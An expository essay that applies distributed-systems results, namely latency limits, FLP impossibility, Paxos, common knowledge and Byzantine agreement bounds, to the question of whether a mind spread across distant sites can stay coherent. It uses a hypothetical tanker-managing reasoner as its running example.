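# Distributed systems theory and the unity of very large minds

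## What it means for a spread-out mind to be coherent

A distributed system is a set of computers that have separate memories and can affect each other only by sending messages. Examples include the internet and a bank's network of cash machines. Distributed systems theory is the branch of computer science that proves what these computers can do together when messages arrive late or never, or when some of the computers break. It was developed for networks and databases, but it applies equally to a mind so large or so fast that its parts have to wait for information about each other. Writers on artificial intelligence and extraterrestrial life have imagined minds that fill a data centre, a planet or the region around a black hole, and have asked whether anything that large could still be one mind.

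The problem arises even at a much smaller scale. Suppose a reasoner with half its hardware near Amsterdam and half near Sydney manages a fleet of tankers. The European half receives a sensor report that one ship is taking on water, and concludes that the ship should make for port. Within the same tenth of a second, the Australian half receives an inspection report showing that the hull is sound and the sensor faulty, and concludes that the ship should sail on. In June 2025, Microsoft gave a median round-trip time of about 250 milliseconds between its West Europe and Australia East cloud regions, so a message takes roughly 125 milliseconds one way. Throughout that tenth of a second, each half is therefore working from evidence the other has not seen, and either could send the ship an order.

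### Three meanings of the word

Someone who asks whether this reasoner is coherent might mean whether it has a shared state, with both halves holding the same information about the hull. They might mean whether it reaches a single decision, so that the ship gets one order. Or they might mean whether each half can affect the other soon enough for both to take part in the same thought.

A mind can easily have one of these without the others. If only Amsterdam may give orders to ships, the tanker gets one order even when the two memories disagree. A committee that votes by post can reach a single decision over several weeks, though nobody would say its members were thinking together. Two people quarrelling across a table influence each other many times a minute but may not reach a decision. Coherence in any of these senses also has little to do with whether the parts want the same things. The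 two halves of the tanker reasoner can have identical goals and still send the ship contradictory orders.

Computer scientists have mostly worked on state and decision. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978), which founded much of the field, showed how many processors can imitate one machine if each keeps its own copy of the machine's state and applies the same commands in the same order.

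The idea of a time window comes from the study of brains. Groups of neurons combine information by oscillating together, and Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, asks how far apart two neurons can be if a signal from one must reach the other within a single period. The distance is at most *v*/*f*, or half that if a reply must also get back. Here *v* is the signal's speed and *f* is the frequency of oscillation. At a million cycles per second, light-speed signals allow a network about the size of a large data centre. At 4 cycles per second, a rate at which the human cortex integrates information, they allow one that covers the surface of the Earth.

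*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (Sendall, 2025) requires the reply, and the longest round trip between any two essential parts must fit inside a "coherence window", whose length depends on the theory of consciousness used. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, Sendall puts the largest possible unified system at 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> metres and calls this far larger than anything on Earth. That comparison is too generous for a 100-millisecond window. Light travels 30,000 km in that time, so it can make a round trip between points at most 15,000 km apart, and Sydney is more than 16,000 km from Amsterdam over the surface. With Microsoft's real delay of 250 milliseconds, the tanker reasoner fails a 100-millisecond window and passes a 500-millisecond one.

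These meanings are easy to confuse. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, report on a meeting about hypothetical machine intelligences powered by black holes. They suggest that latency, the time between sending a message and its arrival, may matter more than power in determining whether such a thing is one coherent intelligence or a looser federation. That sounds like a claim about timing, but they also say that coherence would take continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years, which sounds like a different requirement. They hold that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, and also that a mind on this scale will probably never be tightly synchronized throughout. Both claims can be true if "coherent" means keeping to one purpose, but not if it means influence within a fixed time window.

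### The message-passing model

Proofs need a more exact model. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes the usual one, which consists of nodes and the links between them. Each node has a state and a rule. The rule takes the node's current state and any messages that have just arrived, and returns a new state and any messages to send. Links hold the messages in transit. A node cannot read another node's memory, and it cannot detect whether its own messages have arrived unless it receives a reply.

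The model puts no limit on how clever the rule is. Aspnes points out that the model allows a node to solve the halting problem, which no computer program can solve, between receiving a message and replying to it. For very large minds, this lack of a limit is probably the most important feature of the theory, because the standard impossibility proof relies on what a node doesn't know. The proof describes two histories that look exactly alike to some node, although the right action differs between them. The node must act the same way in both, so it acts wrongly in one of them. A more intelligent node might guess better about what happened far away, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will always act correctly. Anyone who thinks such a theorem wouldn't apply to a superintelligence has to say where the model fails to describe one.

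Theorists vary the model mainly by changing what they assume about time. In a synchronous system the nodes work in rounds, and every message sent in one round arrives before the next begins. Aspnes notes that such systems are hard to build once the parts are very numerous or far apart. In an asynchronous system every message arrives eventually, but the delay has no upper bound. Partial synchrony lies between them, and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributed Systems*, gives two versions. In the first, a bound exists but the nodes don't know it. In the second, a bound begins to hold only from some unknown moment on. The cable between Amsterdam and Sydney is a fair example of the second, since it is predictable for months and then unpredictable for a while after an anchor cuts it.

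Assumptions about failure vary too. With a crash fault, a node stops, though Kuhn notes that it can stop partway through a round with only some of its messages sent. Amsterdam might tell the ship to turn back, then crash before telling Sydney. With a Byzantine fault, a node may do anything. *From Byzantine Failures to Crash Failures in Message-Passing Systems* (2015) gives the typical case, in which a node that should send everyone the same message sends different versions to different nodes and nothing to the rest. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), engineers of private networks can usually plan for crashes alone, while public networks have to allow for Byzantine faults. A mind that runs on its own hardware looks like a private network, but it would have to allow for Byzantine faults if someone broke into part of it.

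The links can fail as well. The anchor causes a partition, which stops messages between two groups of nodes while both groups keep running. Blanton (2026) explains in *Distributed Systems* that a node that gets no reply in an asynchronous system cannot tell whether its message was late or lost, whether the reply was lost, or whether the other node is dead. Lamport had already observed that without physical time there is no way to distinguish a node that has failed from one that is merely pausing. If Sydney goes quiet for two seconds, Amsterdam can declare it dead, but it may be wrong.

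The tanker reasoner can't settle its conflict by going with whichever report came first, either. Lamport defined one event as happening before another if both occur at the same node in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Events with no such chain in either direction are concurrent, as the two hull reports are. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first. A system can still impose an order by using Lamport's method, which stamps each event with a number and breaks ties by an arbitrary ranking of the nodes, so that every node ends up with the same list. But each node must then hear from all the others before it acts, so a single failed node halts the whole system.

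### What light allows

Latency between two points cannot be lower than the time light takes to travel between them. Light travels at 299,792 km per second in a vacuum and at about 204,288 km per second in ordinary long-distance fibre, according to *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021). The last column of the table shows how many one-nanosecond steps a processor could take while waiting for a signal to cross the distance in a vacuum.

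| Path | One way, vacuum | One way, fibre | Processor steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, across a large data centre | 1 microsecond | 1.5 microseconds | 1,000 |
| 15,585 km, Toronto to Sydney | 52 ms | 76 ms | 52 million |
| 20,000 km, to the far side of the Earth | 67 ms | about 100 ms | 67 million |
| 384,400 km, to the Moon | 1.3 s | – | 1.3 billion |

Real networks are somewhat slower than a perfectly direct fibre would be, partly because fibre almost never runs straight between two places, as *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) notes. A round trip from Toronto to Sydney would take 153 milliseconds over a direct fibre, and Microsoft gives a median of 201 milliseconds between its regions there. A perfect cable would save about a quarter of that delay. Sending signals through a vacuum, say by laser between satellites, might save close to half, but the rest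 can't be removed because signals can't travel faster than light.

Whether 201 milliseconds is a long delay depends on how quickly the parts of the system work. Lamport counted a system as distributed when the delay of its messages is "not negligible compared to the time between events in a single process", and said that even a single computer can qualify. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg (2015) expresses a similar comparison as a ratio, dividing the transmission delay *L* by the time *t* that one local processing step takes. The ratio is around one for both human brains and microprocessors. Signals in the brain take from a few milliseconds to 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so *t* is around 10 milliseconds and the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor, a step takes about a nanosecond and a signal crosses the chip in about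 0.3 nanoseconds, so the ratio is about 0.3.

A planet-sized machine can also keep the ratio at one if its steps are long enough. A signal at light speed takes 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross a sphere of radius *R*, so a machine with a step of *t* seconds can have a radius of at most *tc*/2. For a radius of 6,000 km, the step must last at least 0.04 seconds, which allows 25 steps a second. If each request needs an answer within the step, the maximum radius halves to *tc*/4, and the same machine can take only about 12 steps a second. These are worst cases, in which a signal crosses the full diameter, and two points picked at random inside the sphere are on average only about half as far apart.

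The tanker reasoner's ratio depends on its speed. With steps of 10 milliseconds, like a neuron's, the ratio is about 12, hardly worse than the top of Sandberg's range for the brain. With steps of a nanosecond, it is 125 million, even though the hardware is in the same two places. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, treats the distance between an agent's main parts as a cap on how fast the agent can respond as a whole. This makes it hard for a mind to be both large and quick.

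The uncertain term in the ratio is *t*, because the time a transistor takes to switch is not the time a thought takes. If the reasoner needs an hour to plan a voyage, a delay of an eighth of a second hardly matters, provided its two halves exchange only a few messages. If the plan takes a million messages, each of which has to wait for the one before, the delays alone add up to about a day and a half. The ratio therefore cannot measure how unified a machine is unless we also know how often its parts must communicate. Sandberg also does not treat a high ratio as fatal, since subsystems that are each synchronized internally might still form a slower whole.

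### Questions to put to a theorem

A correct theorem about nodes and messages can still tell us little about minds, partly because its assumptions may not hold for a real mind. The Imperial College lecture notes *Distributed Algorithms* state that some very basic problems have no solution in asynchronous systems if the solution must survive failures and the algorithm must be deterministic. This result may not apply to a mind that has reliable clocks or makes some choices at random.

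A mind may not need to solve that exact problem. The tanker needs one order, which doesn't require Amsterdam and Sydney to have identical memories at every instant. A proof that they can't would therefore be no reason to worry about the ship.

It also matters whether a result rules something out or only means that it takes more time, bits or hardware. On an ordinary day, Amsterdam can avoid the conflict over the hull by asking Sydney what it knows and waiting a quarter of a second before giving any order. When the cable is cut, Amsterdam can't tell how long to wait or whether anyone is left in Sydney to answer, and a faster processor won't help it find out.

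## Proofs about agreement when messages are slow or lost

When Sydney goes quiet, Amsterdam can't tell whether it is slow or dead, and the best-known impossibility proof in distributed computing rests on that doubt. The proof concerns consensus, the task of getting all working nodes to decide on one value that some node proposed. Aspnes (2018), in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists three conditions that a consensus protocol has to meet:

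- Agreement: all nodes that decide choose the same value.
- Termination: every node that does not fail eventually decides.
- Validity: the common value is the input of some node.

A node can't change its decision. Any two of the conditions are easy to meet together. If the two halves of the tanker reasoner never decide anything, they never disagree. If each half acts on its own report, both decide promptly. If both always send the ship to port, they agree promptly, but they do so even when both initially favoured sailing on.

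### Why one possible crash is enough

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one node may crash. This holds even when every message arrives intact and exactly once, and nodes may have infinitely many internal states. It also holds for a weaker form of consensus, in which only one node ever has to decide and validity requires only that both outcomes be possible. The nodes lack only synchronized clocks, a bound on delays and a way to detect a crash.

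The proof concerns the state of the whole system, meaning every node's memory plus every message in transit. A state is undecided if it can still lead to either outcome, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and settled if it can lead to only one, even if no node has detected this.

1. Some starting state is undecided. Suppose instead that every starting state is settled, and line them up so that each differs from the next in one node's input. Some lead to "port" and some to "sail on", so somewhere in the line a "port" state stands beside a "sail on" state. Say they differ only in Sydney's input, and let Sydney crash before it does anything. The other nodes must still decide, and they see no difference between the two states, so they reach the same outcome from both. One of the two was therefore not settled as supposed.

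2. From any undecided state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system undecided. Suppose it can't, so that delivering some message *m* always settles the matter. Then there must be two states, one step apart, such that delivering *m* in the earlier state settles on "port" and delivering it in the later state settles on "sail on". If the step between them happens at a different node from the one that receives *m*, the order of the two events makes no difference, and one state would be settled both ways. If both events happen at the same node, let that node fall silent. The rest must decide without it, since it may be dead. But it may also wake up, and then one order of events leads to "port" and the other to "sail on", so their decision is wrong in one of the two cases.

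3. Now repeat the second step forever. Take the nodes in turn and give each its oldest message, choosing the other deliveries so that the system stays undecided. Every node keeps working, every message arrives, and nobody ever decides.

No node crashes in that endless run. The run can occur because a node might crash, which forces the others to be ready to decide without a silent node. According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), the result surprised people because it needs only one failure of a very simple kind. The timing of that failure matters, since Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always works if any dead nodes were dead from the start and a majority are alive.

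The theorem rules out a guarantee of termination, but agreement still holds, since one node never chooses "port" and another "sail on" in the endless run. The run also needs a particular sequence of delays, which an ordinary network is unlikely to produce for long, though an enemy in control of the network might sustain it longer. *Time is not a Healer, but it Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) describes Constable's version of the proof, from which one can extract an algorithm that computes the endless run for a given protocol.

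### What it takes to get round the theorem

One way around the problem is to let the nodes flip coins. *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) gives a protocol for *N* nodes of which up to *t* may crash, where *t* < *N*/2. In each round, every node sends its current preference to all the others and waits for *N* − *t* preferences. If more than *N*/2 of them are for the same value, the node sends a vote to ratify that value. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for *N* − *t* of these second messages. A node that receives at least one ratifying vote adopts the value, a node that receives more than *t* decides on it, and a node that receives only blanks flips a coin for its next preference.

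Two values can't both have a majority, so all ratifying votes in a round are for the same value. If one node receives more than *t* of these votes, every other node receives at least one, because each misses at most *t* messages. All nodes then have the same preference and decide in the next round. Infinite runs are still possible, but as Aspnes explains, their total probability is zero.

The expected wait can be long. With five nodes and two possible crashes, an unlucky order of delivery can delay agreement until all five coins match, which happens one time in 16. With a hundred nodes and 49 possible crashes, the corresponding chance is tiny. But Ben-Or showed that the expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of faulty nodes grows no faster than the square root of *N*.

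*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) keeps the nodes deterministic and relies on partial synchrony. The nodes must never disagree, however badly the network performs, but they are guaranteed to decide only once message delays become bounded and stay bounded long enough for them to finish. To survive *t* crashes, such a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 nodes. With only 2*t*, a network failure could split the nodes into equal halves, and each half could assume the other had crashed and decide alone. The tanker reasoner therefore needs at least three sites if it has to survive the loss of one.

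Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) addresses the uncertainty about whether silent nodes have crashed. Each node keeps a list of others that it suspects of having crashed. In the usual implementation, every node regularly announces that it is alive, and a node that hears nothing from another for long enough adds it to the list. If the missing announcement arrives later, the node removes the suspect and waits longer next time. Nodes can reach consensus even if the lists always contain some mistakes. They need only that each crashed node is eventually suspected permanently by some working node, that eventually no node suspects one particular working node, and that a majority keep working. If the lists never become that accurate, the nodes may fail to decide, but they never reach different decisions. So if Amsterdam wrongly declares Sydney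 dead after two seconds, the mistake can only delay agreement.

### One decision with two of five sites down

Paxos, a consensus algorithm by Leslie Lamport, keeps agreement safe even when nodes stop and restart, and when messages arrive late, twice or never (Lamport, 2001, *Paxos Made Simple*). Suppose the tanker reasoner has added sites in Toronto, Singapore and São Paulo, and that Singapore and São Paulo are down when the hull reports come in.

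1. Amsterdam picks proposal number 1 and asks every site to promise never to accept a lower-numbered proposal. Sydney and Toronto promise, which with Amsterdam itself makes three of five. None of them has accepted anything before, so Amsterdam may propose whatever it likes.

2. Amsterdam asks them to accept proposal 1, "make for port". All three write it down and accept. A majority has now accepted the proposal, and the choice is final.

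3. Amsterdam and Sydney go down before they can tell anyone, and Singapore and São Paulo come back. Singapore has seen only the report of a sound hull and wants the ship to sail on. It picks proposal number 2 and obtains promises from São Paulo and Toronto, a majority with itself.

4. Toronto sends its record of proposal 1 along with its promise. A proposer that learns of earlier proposals must put forward the value of the highest-numbered one, so Singapore proposes "make for port".

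Only Toronto was up on both occasions, but one shared site was enough. Any two groups of three drawn from five sites share at least one member, so every later majority includes a site that took part in the earlier choice. The method depends on each site keeping its records through a restart, and it prevents two sites cut off from the other three from deciding anything until the network recovers.

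In this example Amsterdam needs two round trips to Sydney, which take about half a second at Microsoft's median delay. A mind that makes many decisions can decide faster, because a standing leader can carry out the first exchange once for a series of later decisions. Each of those decisions then takes about a quarter of a second, and the leader can start the next before the previous one is complete.

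In Paxos, the endless run of the 1985 theorem occurs when two sites keep blocking each other's proposals. Singapore obtains promises for number 2 just before Amsterdam can get number 1 accepted, Amsterdam then tries number 3, and so on. Having a single leader ends this cycle. Electing one reliably requires either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If the election goes wrong and two sites both act as leader, agreement still holds.

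The theorem is a fairly mild limit for a mind that must settle on one plan. The mind can do so if most of its sites can reach each other and the network is sometimes steady. But it can't guarantee a decision by any particular time, so a site facing a possible emergency needs a standing rule for what to do when no order arrives.

### Acting at the same moment

If the replies to Amsterdam in step 2 had been lost, the choice would still have been final, but no site could have known that. Lamport notes that this can happen, and that the nodes may have to make another proposal to find out what they chose. A distributed mind can therefore reach a decision before any part of it knows. This does no harm if the parts can carry out the plan one after another, but it matters if they have to act together.

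Suppose two tugs are pulling the damaged tanker off a reef, one steered from Amsterdam and one from Sydney. If both pull at once, the ship comes free, but if one pulls alone, its line snaps. This is the two generals' problem, in which two armies on separate hills must attack at the same moment and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Confirmations don't solve it, because if Sydney confirms Amsterdam's order, Sydney can't be sure the confirmation arrived, and if Amsterdam confirms the confirmation, Amsterdam can't be sure that message arrived either.

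Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of messages is enough. If any plan worked, there would be one that needed the fewest delivered messages. In that plan, the tug that sends the last message pulls without knowing whether it arrived, so the other tug must pull even if it didn't. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest. The only plan that never breaks a line is one in which neither tug ever pulls. Relaxing the timing, so that if one tug pulls the other only has to pull eventually, doesn't help. The result doesn't apply to Paxos, because Paxos doesn't guarantee that a site that loses contact for good will ever decide.

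The tugs lack common knowledge. A node knows a fact if the fact is true in every history that fits what the node has seen. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that the generals could attack safely only with common knowledge of the attack, but each message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". If messages may fail to arrive, or may take any length of time, sending them cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages.

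The same obstacle can arise on a perfectly reliable cable. Suppose a message from Amsterdam to Sydney always takes either 125 or 126 milliseconds and doesn't record when it was sent. After 126 milliseconds, Amsterdam knows that Sydney knows its content. But Sydney can't tell which delay occurred, so it has to wait a millisecond after receiving the message to be sure that Amsterdam knows this. Each further level of "Amsterdam knows that Sydney knows" takes one more millisecond. After a second there are 875 levels, and the number remains finite however long they wait.

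Common knowledge fails here because the delay is uncertain, not because the sites are far apart. If both sites knew that the delay was exactly 125 milliseconds, the message's content would be common knowledge on arrival. A timestamped message and a perfectly shared clock would also be enough. In principle, a mind as wide as the solar system could have common knowledge if its delays were perfectly predictable, but a mind in one room could not if its delays varied by a microsecond and it had no such clock.

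Real systems always have some imprecision in their timing, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, such systems can't gain new common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) that even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal fall short, because the time their brains take to process what they see is slightly uncertain. No mind or partnership we know of meets this strict standard, so it is a poor test of whether a large machine is unified.

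Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms, which support looser kinds of joint action:

| Form of knowledge | What the nodes can do | What it requires of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Act at the same instant | Known exact delay, or a known maximum delay and a perfectly shared clock |
| Timestamped | Act when their own clocks show an agreed time | Known maximum delay and a known maximum difference between clocks |
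| Within an interval | Act within a fixed time of each other | Arrival everywhere within a fixed spread of times |
| Eventual | All act at some time | Certain arrival, after any delay |

The tugs need only the timestamped form. If messages always arrive within 200 milliseconds and the clocks never differ by more than 5 milliseconds, Amsterdam can order both tugs to start pulling one second from now, and they will start within 5 milliseconds of each other, a gap too short to affect the towlines.

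Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge so that it no longer has to arise everywhere at the same instant. In their example, two generals must each start preparing at least an hour before a sundown attack. Around noon, one sends the other an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown. Yet the sender can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the receiver when he arrives. Under the new definition they have common knowledge, because the sender *as she sends* knows that the receiver *as she receives* will know, and so on. This seems the better notion for very large minds, whose parts could have common knowledge of a plan in this sense without acquiring it simultaneously, though it still requires that the message get through.

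### When almost knowing is enough

If messages can disappear, a hundred levels of knowledge may be no better than one. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who gain if both choose A in one situation or both choose B in another. A player who chooses B alone loses more than they could have gained, while the other loses nothing. Only one player learns which situation they are in. If it calls for B, her computer sends a message, the other player's computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

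The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the informed player Lizzi and the other Joanna, and gives the situation that calls for B a probability of 0.49. With a 1% chance of losing each message, the computers send 100 messages on average. If Joanna receives nothing, the situation almost certainly calls for A, and she chooses A. If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, either her message was lost (1%) or the reply was (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna is choosing A, so Lizzi does too. Joanna then faces the same calculation if she has received just one message. The reasoning repeats for any number of messages, so neither player ever chooses B. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, found that the conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and with groups of more than two players.

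This result depends on how the players count their losses. Lizzi backs out because she alone loses if she chooses B and Joanna doesn't. Two parts of one mind with the same goals would instead count any mismatch as a loss to both. Lizzi could then choose B whenever the situation called for it, and Joanna could choose B whenever she received at least one message. With 1% of messages lost, neither would have a reason to depart from this rule unless the loss from a mismatch were more than 99 times the gain from success. The e-mail game is therefore better evidence about allies with separate interests than about a single mind whose parts exchange unreliable messages.

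Even a single reasoner has to accept some risk of a snapped line, and the size of that risk depends on how messages get lost. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, Amsterdam can send the order three times and start its own tug regardless, and the chance that Sydney receives none of them is one in a million. If an enemy chooses which messages to stop, the risk is harder to reduce. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes a protocol that uses secret coin flips to hold the chance of disagreement to 1/*R* after *R* rounds of messages, provided the enemy can't see the coins. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) proves that no protocol can do better. At 125 milliseconds a round, reducing the risk to 1% takes 12.5 seconds, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 35 hours. An anchor that cuts the cable stops all three copies of the order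 at once, so it is closer to the enemy's case than to independent losses.

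## Proofs about agreement when some parts are faulty or compromised

Someone who breaks into the Toronto site can forge messages as well as stop them, whereas an anchor that cuts a cable can only stop them. If the intruder switches Toronto off, the tanker reasoner's other four sites can still decide by Paxos. But if the intruder keeps it running, Toronto can accept "make for port" from Amsterdam and Sydney, then conceal this and accept "sail on" from Singapore and São Paulo. Each group counts a majority of three sites out of five, so the ship gets two conflicting orders. Paxos relies on any two majorities sharing a site, and here the only site they share is the compromised one.

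A Byzantine node can leave the other nodes with conflicting information, rather than just less information, as a dead node does. Averaging the reported values doesn't solve this, because a faulty processor can report different values to different processors, so that each computes a different average (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*). This can happen even without an attacker. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty device that puts a marginal voltage on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

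### Three sites and one liar

Three processors can't tolerate one faulty one, at least with ordinary unsigned messages. According to Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper, people had generally assumed they could. Suppose Amsterdam sends an order to Sydney and Toronto, which then compare what they received. A site is sound if it follows its program. Sound receivers must follow the same order, and if Amsterdam is sound, that order must be the one it sent. The proof compares three cases.

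1. Only Toronto is corrupt. Amsterdam orders "port", but Toronto reports to Sydney that it received "sail on". Sydney must follow "port".
2. Only Sydney is corrupt. Amsterdam orders "sail on", but Sydney reports to Toronto that it received "port". Toronto must follow "sail on".
3. Only Amsterdam is corrupt. It sends "port" to Sydney and "sail on" to Toronto, and both report truthfully what they received.

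In case 3, Sydney has the same messages as in case 1, so it follows "port". Toronto has the same messages as in case 2, so it follows "sail on". The two sound sites therefore follow different orders.

Further questions don't help, because the corrupt site can keep up its pretense. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments of this kind have "proved" false results before, but Pease and colleagues give a rigorous version that holds even for infinitely many rounds of messages. Karlin and Yao, in work cited by *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015), showed that random choices don't remove the limit either.

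The general bound follows from the case of three. Suppose some protocol let 3*f* nodes agree even when *f* of them were corrupt. Three sites could each simulate *f* of those nodes, and a single corrupt site would corrupt only *f* of them. The three sites could then agree despite one corrupt member, which is impossible. Tolerating *f* Byzantine nodes therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 nodes in total.

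Four sites are enough to tolerate one fault. Suppose Singapore is added as a third receiver, and each receiver forwards Amsterdam's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If Amsterdam is sound, each sound receiver holds at least two true copies, so it follows the true order. If Amsterdam is corrupt, all three receivers are sound, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result, using an agreed default if no version has a majority.

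The same bound applies even if a mind settles for rough agreement. Lamport and colleagues considered a version of the problem in which sound generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a sound commander ordered. Anyone who could solve this version could also use it to send an exact order, by letting an attack time of 1:00 mean "attack" and 2:00 mean "retreat".

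### Routes, rounds and messages

So far every node has had a direct line to every other. If messages have to pass through intermediate nodes, a corrupt one can alter them. If the sender sends a copy along each of 2*f* + 1 routes that share no intermediate node, at most *f* routes can be corrupt, so most copies arrive intact. With only 2*f* routes, the receiver might get *f* copies of "port" and *f* of "sail on", and couldn't tell which were false. Agreement without signed messages therefore needs at least 2*f* + 1 separate routes between any two nodes, as well as enough nodes.

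Agreement also takes time. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) prove that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in *f* or fewer rounds if at least two nodes are sound. They start with a run in which the sender gives one order, then change one message at a time until they reach a run in which it gives a different order. With so few rounds, they can choose each change so that at least one sound node never sees it. The decision must therefore stay the same from the first run to the last, but those two runs require different decisions. The result holds even if corrupt nodes only fail to pass messages on.

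Agreement also requires a minimum number of messages. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, compare two runs without faults, one with the order "port" and the other with the order "sail on". Suppose some node exchanges messages with only *f* others across both runs. An attacker who corrupts those *f* nodes can make them behave towards that node as in the "port" run and towards everyone else as in the "sail on" run. The node then follows "port" while the other correct nodes follow "sail on", so agreement fails. Each of the *n* nodes must therefore exchange messages with at least *f* + 1 others across the two runs. Since each message involves two nodes, the two runs together contain at least *n*(*f* + 1)/2 messages, and at least one of them contains *n*(*f* + 1)/4 or more.

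### What a signature changes

In case 3 above, Sydney couldn't prove what Amsterdam had sent it. If Amsterdam had to sign its orders in a way nobody could forge, Sydney and Toronto would each soon hold two contradictory signed orders from Amsterdam, and both would know Amsterdam was corrupt. They could then follow an agreed default, such as heading for port.

A corrupt sender might stay silent until the last round and then send its order to one sound node, which has no time left to pass it on. Dolev and Strong's protocol, as explained on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), prevents this with chains of signatures. In round *k*, a node accepts an order only if the order carries the signatures of *k* different nodes, starting with the sender's. The node then adds its own signature and forwards the order to everyone. After *f* + 1 rounds, a node that has accepted exactly one order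 follows it, and otherwise uses the default. An order that arrives in the last round must carry *f* + 1 signatures, at least one of them from a sound node, which has already sent the order to everyone else. Nodes forward at most two different orders, since two are enough to prove that the sender is corrupt.

This works however many nodes are corrupt. But if the nodes are voting, and the result should respect any opinion that all the sound nodes share, the sound nodes must outnumber the corrupt ones. A signed vote therefore needs at least 2*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* corrupt ones.

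| Needed to survive *f* Byzantine nodes | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, if delays have a known bound | 3*f* + 1 | Any number for one node's order, 2*f* + 1 for a vote |
| Nodes, under partial synchrony | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |
| Routes | 2*f* + 1 separate ones between any two nodes | Enough to keep the sound nodes connected |
| Rounds, if delays have a known bound | *f* + 1 | *f* + 1 |
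| Messages among *n* nodes | *n*(*f* + 1)/4 | The larger of (*n* − 1)/2 and (1 + *f*/2)<sup>2</sup> |

The table's second row matters most for a mind spread over the Earth. Dwork and colleagues found that under partial synchrony, signatures don't increase the number of faults a system can survive. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n = 3f in Partial Synchrony* (2019) gives a proof that again fits three sites. Suppose the link between Amsterdam and Sydney is slow and Toronto is corrupt. Toronto sends Amsterdam a signed vote for "port" and Sydney a signed vote for "sail on". Amsterdam can't tell this from a run in which Sydney has crashed and both surviving sites favour "port", so it must eventually decide on "port" without hearing from Sydney. For the same reason, Sydney decides on "sail on". When the link recovers, the two sites can compare Toronto's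 signatures and prove that it cheated, but the ship has already received conflicting orders.

### A mind of 100 modules

Suppose a reasoner has 100 modules that must all act on an order from one of them. Without signatures, it can tolerate up to 33 corrupt modules, since 3 × 33 + 1 = 100. Tolerating that many takes at least 34 rounds and 850 messages in the worst case. With modules as far apart as Amsterdam and Sydney, 34 rounds take a little over four seconds. Light can cross a large data centre 34 times in 34 microseconds.

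These are lower limits, and the early protocols sent far more messages than the minimum. In the unsigned method of 1982, each node forwards what it heard about what others heard, to a depth of 33, which takes about 10<sup>65</sup> messages for 100 modules. Dolev and Strong reduced the number to a polynomial in the number of nodes, but their method takes 136 rounds. With signatures and bounded delays, no module has to send any other more than two messages, so fewer than 20,000 messages are enough, in 34 rounds. Signatures would also let the reasoner tolerate up to 98 corrupt modules when passing on a single order, in 99 rounds, or up to 49 when taking a vote.

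Guaranteeing agreement among a million modules when 333,333 are corrupt takes at least 83 billion messages without signatures. It can also take 333,334 rounds, which last more than eleven hours at intercontinental distances. Few decisions should need that many rounds, because the minimum falls when fewer modules are corrupt than the protocol is built to survive. *Optimal Early Termination for Dishonest Majority Broadcast*, by Deligios, Klasovita and Liu-Zhang, gives a formula by which the minimum is four rounds if only two modules are corrupt.

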